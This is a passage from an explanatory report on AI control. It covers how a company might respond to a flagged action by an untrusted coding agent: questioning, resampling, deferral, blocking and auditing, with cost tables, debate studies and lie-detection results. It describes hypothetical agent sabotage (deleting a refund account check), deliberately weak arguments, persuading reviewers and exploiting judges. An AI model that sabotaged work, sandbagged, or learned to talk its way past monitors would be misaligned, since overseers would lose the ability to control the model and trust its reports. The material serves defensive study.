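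The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge tested its objections. In the two pairings that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own once the critic had responded. It summarised the critic's objections instead of testing them. The researchers regard this explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings.

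These conditions are hard to meet for a company that distrusts its agent. A trusted system is usually weaker than the agent, so it may not know enough to be a useful critic. A second copy of the agent would know enough, but it might share the aim that led the first to delete the account check, and so could agree that the deletion was safe. None of these experiments tested a critic that had a reason to protect the speaker.

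In a simpler version, one model argues both sides. In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people each answered four questions after talking with a language model that was right about three of them. Half first read arguments from the model for both possible answers. This didn't improve their accuracy overall, but they did better on the questions the model had got wrong. The researchers found that advantage in an analysis they hadn't planned, so the result needs repeating. The shop could ask its agent for the best case against deleting the account check, and an engineer could follow up anything specific. A weak answer would prove little, since an agent with something to hide could argue badly on purpose.

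One objection from a critic is usually enough. Elasky and colleagues got nearly all of the benefit from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports a partial exception in training, where an AI judge's verdicts serve as the reward. When the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning, its verdicts stayed more reliable with a critic than with a single speaker, and more reliable still when the speaker could answer the critic. With the ordinary judge, the speaker's reply did not help.

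Training speakers against a judge is risky because they can learn what the judge will accept. Carro and colleagues cite work in which training with debate made models better at mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's mistakes. An opposing speaker makes this exploitation harder but does not rule it out.

### Verified claims and independent votes

Verification can reduce how much a reviewer has to rely on judgment. For questions based on articles, Kenton and colleagues gave advisers and judges a tool that checked whether a quoted passage appeared in the article. All but the weakest judge did better on these questions with debate than when answering alone. On questions with no article, debate helped little or not at all. The tool's contribution is unclear, because the advisers on the article questions also had information that the judges lacked. A verified quotation can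 also mislead if it leaves out the sentence that follows.

Even a claim that an engineer could test, such as that a second account check exists, protects the shop only if someone tests it. The judges checked less after hearing from a critic, even though they had the problem and the answer in front of them.

Several reviewers may also do better than one if they decide separately. Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of small groups who had read a debate, giving more weight to confident members. Accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the question did not raise accuracy further.

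AI panels gained less. Voting didn't significantly improve their accuracy, and requiring three copies of the same model to agree reduced it from 49% to 44%. In panels of identical models that didn't have to agree, outnumbered judges gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Discussion helped panels of seven judges drawn from five models, but those judges' instructions also gave them different personal backgrounds, so it isn't clear which kind of variety mattered.

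A company that uses several reviewers should therefore collect their verdicts before the reviewers talk to one another. Three reviewers for each of the 585 flags would mean 1,755 reviews, so the shop would probably use three reviewers only for changes as risky as the one to its refund code.

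## Safety and usefulness compared

Every response to a flag takes engineers' time or computing power, or loses some of the agent's good work, so a company has to choose between them. To choose well, it needs to know how much harm each response prevents and how much good work it keeps, measured under the same conditions.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test uses the same tasks, reviewer and audit budget for every response. If a company tried questioning with a reviewer that flagged 5% of harmless actions and resampling with one that flagged 1%, any difference in results might come from the reviewers.

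The audit budget is easy to overlook. Suppose an engineer spends ten minutes checking what the agent says in each of 585 hearings, or 97.5 hours in all. In that time, engineers who need half an hour per change could audit 195 changes without hearing from the agent. If only the hearings got those hours, the test would credit questioning with whatever the engineers found. (These figures are illustrative.)

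The tester can then plot each response on a graph, with usefulness on one axis and safety on the other. One response beats another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The responses that no other response beats form the frontier. A company that uses any other response could switch to one on the frontier and gain safety or usefulness without losing either. The choice between two responses on the frontier depends on how harmful misses and lost work are.

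Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated reviewer that checks a widely used coding agent's riskier actions in two stages. The first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. On its own, it blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. The second stage reasons at length about the actions the first one flagged. With both stages, the reviewer blocked 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of dangerous ones.

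Neither version is better overall. In an illustrative calculation using the earlier loss values of 2 for blocking good work and 100 for missing a harmful action, adding the second stage reduces the total loss only if fewer than about 1.5% of actions are harmful. The miss rates come from only 52 real actions, so the true miss rate for both stages together could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

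Another way to choose is to set a level of safety and then keep as much usefulness as possible. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models an agent that either acts or asks, and a person who either trusts it or oversees it. It proves that at least one safe combination of their behaviour uses the least oversight and also leaves neither side able to gain by changing only its own behaviour while keeping the combination safe. But the proof assumes that the agent and the person share a reward, which a company can't assume about an untrusted agent.

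### Why a safety figure needs a false-alarm rate

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the agent's ordinary requests for permission. The testers rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the automated reviewer blocked 89%. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

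The gap is large, but the 89% is hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the automated reviewer would have blocked in the same experiment.

If 1% of actions were harmful, about 69% of the reviewer's flags would be right at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, which Anthropic had measured on its employees' ordinary work, but fewer than 10% at a rate of 8.5%. (These figures are illustrative.)

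BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a test on harder cases, in which permitted and forbidden targets were deliberately similar. The automated reviewer stopped 19% of actions that went beyond what the user had authorised (27 of 142) and 20% of acceptable actions (22 of 111). An action it had blocked was therefore no more likely to be forbidden than one it had allowed. BestHub's account is second-hand, and an AI model did the initial grading, so this is weaker evidence than a published study would be.

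### Evidence on questioning

Research on AI control has found that responses such as resampling and deferral can prevent much of the harm an untrusted agent attempts while keeping most of its useful work. It has not established whether questioning the agent first would do better, and there seems to be no sound direct comparison using the same tasks, reviewer and audit budget.

The closest evidence comes from Anthropic, whose automated reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but none of the agent's own words. The company removed those words so that the agent couldn't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. When Anthropic included them, along with the results the agent's tools had returned, the reviewer did worse on the test of real dangerous actions. When Anthropic also removed the user's messages, leaving only the actions, the reviewer missed the fewest dangerous actions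 but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

This supports judging actions without the agent's commentary, but Anthropic gives no figures for the drop, and it added the agent's words and the tool results together, so either could have caused it. The words were remarks the agent had made while working, and a reviewer who asks it a specific question about three deleted lines may get a more useful answer.

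### Comparing two questioners

There is no direct comparison, but the earlier formula for the value of a hearing can show how good questioning has to be to be worthwhile. As before, 90 of the 585 flagged actions are harmful and 495 are harmless, and questioning the agent takes no time or resources.

A questioner with a balanced accuracy of 0.65, the score of the best probe on lies that researchers had trained into models, might clear 60% of the harmless actions and 30% of the harmful ones. Clearing the harmless actions saves 594, as in the earlier example, but the 27 harmful actions it lets through cost 2,700. The company is therefore 2,106 worse off than if it had blocked every flagged action.

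One with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 might clear 70% of the harmless actions and 6% of the harmful ones. It would then save 693 and add 540 in losses, for a gain of 153.

Many different pairs of rates give the same balanced accuracy, so we can't conclude from that score alone that 0.82 is good enough and 0.65 is not.

| Balanced accuracy | Harmless actions cleared | Harmful actions cleared | Gain or loss compared with blocking |
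|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 60% | 30% | −2,106 |
| 0.65 | 32% | 2% | +137 |
| 0.82 | 82% | 18% | −808 |
| 0.82 | 70% | 6% | +153 |

All figures here are illustrative. A cautious questioner with a lower score can be more useful than a lenient one with a higher score, because clearing a harmful action is 50 times as bad as blocking a piece of good work. At that ratio, a questioner that scores 0.65 is worth using only if it clears fewer than 3.7% of harmful actions, and one that scores 0.82 only if it clears fewer than 7.9%. A company should ask how often a questioner clears harmful actions and how often it blocks good work, both measured at the threshold the company plans to use.

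Two more misses would also wipe out the better questioner's gain of 153, and its error rates could easily be that much worse on real flags than in tests. The reviewer has already let through the actions that looked innocent, so the harmless actions it flags are the ones that look most like sabotage. A questioner that relies on the same signs as the reviewer will struggle to clear them.

Some lies are also harder to detect than others. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) tested a detector that used only the probabilities behind a model's answers. Its AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.68 as the model became more confident in its false answers. A detector that read the model's internal activity stayed near 0.95. The experiment used one fairly small model that the researchers had told to deceive, so the exact figures may not carry over to other agents. But a company that tested its questioner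 mainly on hesitant lies could badly overestimate how well it would catch confident ones.

### The responses side by side

The table compares the responses on the same scale, using the running example. Safety is the share of harm that the company prevents or undoes, out of the harm from all 100 harmful actions. Usefulness is the share of the agent's good work that the company keeps. The last column shows the loss on the 585 flagged actions.

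| Response to flagged actions | Safety | Usefulness | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow them all | 0% | 100% | 9,000 |
| Allow and audit later, with half the damage permanent | 45% | 100% | 4,500 |
| Question (60% of harmless and 30% of harmful cleared) | 63% | 98% | 3,096 |
| Resample without checking, with harm repeating 10% of the time | 76.5% | 100% | 1,350 |
| Question (70% of harmless and 6% of harmful cleared) | 84.6% | 98.5% | 837 |
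| Defer to a trusted system that makes harmful mistakes in 0.5% of steps | 87.1% | 97% | 878 |
| Block them all | 90% | 95% | 990 |

These figures are illustrative and use the same assumptions as the earlier examples. The last four responses form the frontier. Resampling beats both the weaker questioner and later auditing on both measures, even though auditing is the only response here that gets 585 audits from engineers.

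The better questioner has the smallest loss of the four options on the frontier, but it beats deferral by only 41, less than half the loss from one miss. If harm repeated only 1% of the time, resampling would have the smallest loss, at 585. If only 5% of the damage were permanent when the audits took place, auditing later would have a loss of 450, not counting the engineers' time. The ranking therefore depends on the agent and the kind of work, so a company has to measure these quantities for itself.

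A company also has to know when each response is likely to fail.

| Response | What it needs | What it costs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | A model whose answers vary, and a step that can wait | Computing time, and sometimes a better first answer | The model repeats the harm, or does it in a way the reviewer misses |
| Deferral | A trusted system or person who can do the step | Slower or weaker work | The substitute can't do the step, or builds on sabotaged work |
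| Blocking | A safe point at which to stop | The good work in every false alarm, and sometimes the rest of the task | Stopping causes harm |
| Auditing later | Reversible damage and enough engineers | Engineers' time, and whatever damage can't be undone | The damage becomes permanent first, or the auditor doesn't recognise it |
| Questioning | Facts that someone can check, or answers that differ between harmful and harmless actions | Time, and the agent learns what the reviewer noticed | The reviewer believes a false explanation |

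Resampling and questioning share a weakness because both rely on the model that the reviewer suspects. Deferring to a different system or having an engineer check the action is less likely to fail for the same reason, so it is better to combine resampling or questioning with one of these than with each other.

### Hold the action and ask

In the payment case, the reviewer could hold the forty lines, ask the agent what now stops refunds from going to the wrong account, and release the code only if an engineer confirms the answer. A false answer would then do harm only if the engineer failed to catch it.

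The customers have to wait, however, and even a short wait can cancel out the benefit. The better questioner's gain of 153 is only 0.26 per hearing, about an eighth of the loss from blocking one piece of good work. If the delay and the engineer's time outweigh that gain, the shop should block without asking. It would make more sense to hold hearings only for changes like this one, where the work is urgent and the agent may know of something an engineer can look up.

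Anthropic uses a variant in which the agent responds with new work. When the automated reviewer blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason and tells it to find a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over. A false alarm then usually leads to only one retry. In the payment case, the reviewer could tell the agent that the shop won't accept a repair without the account check, and the agent could submit a repair that keeps the check.

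The reviewer doesn't have to judge an explanation, but the agent learns what the reviewer objected to and gets another try. A limit on retries therefore matters more for an untrusted agent than for one that merely tends to overstep.

### Act first and hear later

Alternatively, the reviewer could reject the forty lines immediately, have the same model generate several new repairs, and ask an engineer to approve one that keeps the account check. Refunds could be working that afternoon. On Thursday, someone could ask the agent, in its original session, why it deleted the check.

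This order lets the reviewer see the other repairs before the agent learns of any suspicion, and it prevents the agent's answer from getting the forty lines released. The agent may still want to be trusted next time, which could bias its answer. But if it names a second account check and an engineer finds it, the shop can tell the reviewer about that check and avoid similar false alarms.

Once the shop has a good replacement, it gains little by reopening the original decision. Suppose, for illustration, that the replacement is worth three quarters as much as the original, so releasing the original would gain only 0.5 instead of 2. The better questioner's clearances would then save 173 but still add 540 in losses. A later hearing is more useful for improving the reviewer's rules than for deciding whether to restore the old code.

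If the shop acts before hearing the agent, it should stop the suspicious action unless the action is easy to undo. Casper and Mindermann cite Google Cloud's proposal to group an agent's actions so that someone can reverse each group as a unit. A company could then let some actions through and hear the agent later, as it might with an edit to a help page. They also cite Singapore's guidance for agents, which calls for human approval of high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything past a limit the user has set. The payment change is at least high-stakes and irreversible.

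### Accept admissions but give denials no weight

Under a third rule, the reviewer treats an admission as evidence against the action. If the agent denies wrongdoing, the reviewer does what it would have done without asking. In the payment case, the forty lines stay blocked whether the agent says the deletion was safe or admits that it meant to open a gap, but the admission also leads engineers to start examining the agent's other work.

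Under this rule, an agent can't get a harmful action cleared by defending it, because nothing the agent says in its own favour changes the decision. In the formula, the share of harmful actions that hearings wrongly clear is therefore zero.

A denial carries some information, but in the earlier example it left the chance of harm at 12.8%, far above the 2% at which the reviewer could allow the action. Ignoring the denial therefore changes no decisions.

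If the reviewer was going to block the action anyway, an admission doesn't change the immediate outcome either, though it helps engineers decide what to examine. It is worth more when the company normally lets flagged actions run and audits them later. Suppose 10% of the damage is permanent when the audits take place, so that auditing all 585 flagged actions costs 900. If the agent admits 20% of the harmful actions beforehand, the company can stop those 18 and save 180. If it also falsely admits 1% of the harmless ones, stopping them loses about 10. (These figures are illustrative.)

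False confessions can undo this gain. Cooney and colleagues asked three ordinary models about four kinds of misconduct that nobody had trained them to commit, such as inventing citations. Two Qwen models falsely confessed in at most 2.5% of their answers about each kind, but Llama 3.3 70B did so in 17.5% to 20%. If the agent falsely confessed to 20% of its harmless actions, the company would stop 99 of them and lose 198, more than the 180 it saved. Admissions would then be equally common for harmful and harmless actions, so an admission would not help the company tell them apart.

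The rule could also teach the agent to stop admitting things. OpenAI avoids this in its confession training by letting the model keep its original reward. Barak and colleagues, quoted in Willison (2026), compare this to an anonymous tip line. If the company trains the agent on the tasks it completes, a reviewer who blocks the confessed action takes that reward away. The company should therefore keep the outcome of hearings out of that training. It still has to act on what it hears, because confessions are a tool for diagnosing problems, not preventing them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior*.

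Under this rule, a true explanation can't rescue a harmless action unless someone can check it. The better questioner rescues about 347 harmless actions by judging what the agent says, while this rule rescues none that way. If the agent deleted the account check for a good reason but can't point to anything an engineer could test, the shop discards a sound repair.

The shop can recover some of this by treating the agent's statements as leads and releasing code based only on what an engineer finds. As an illustration, suppose engineers can confirm a decisive fact for just 20% of the harmless flagged actions and never wrongly confirm one for a harmful action. The shop then saves 198, more than the 153 it gains from the better questioner, provided that asking and checking cost less than 0.34 per flag. A single wrong confirmation would cost 100, about half of that saving.
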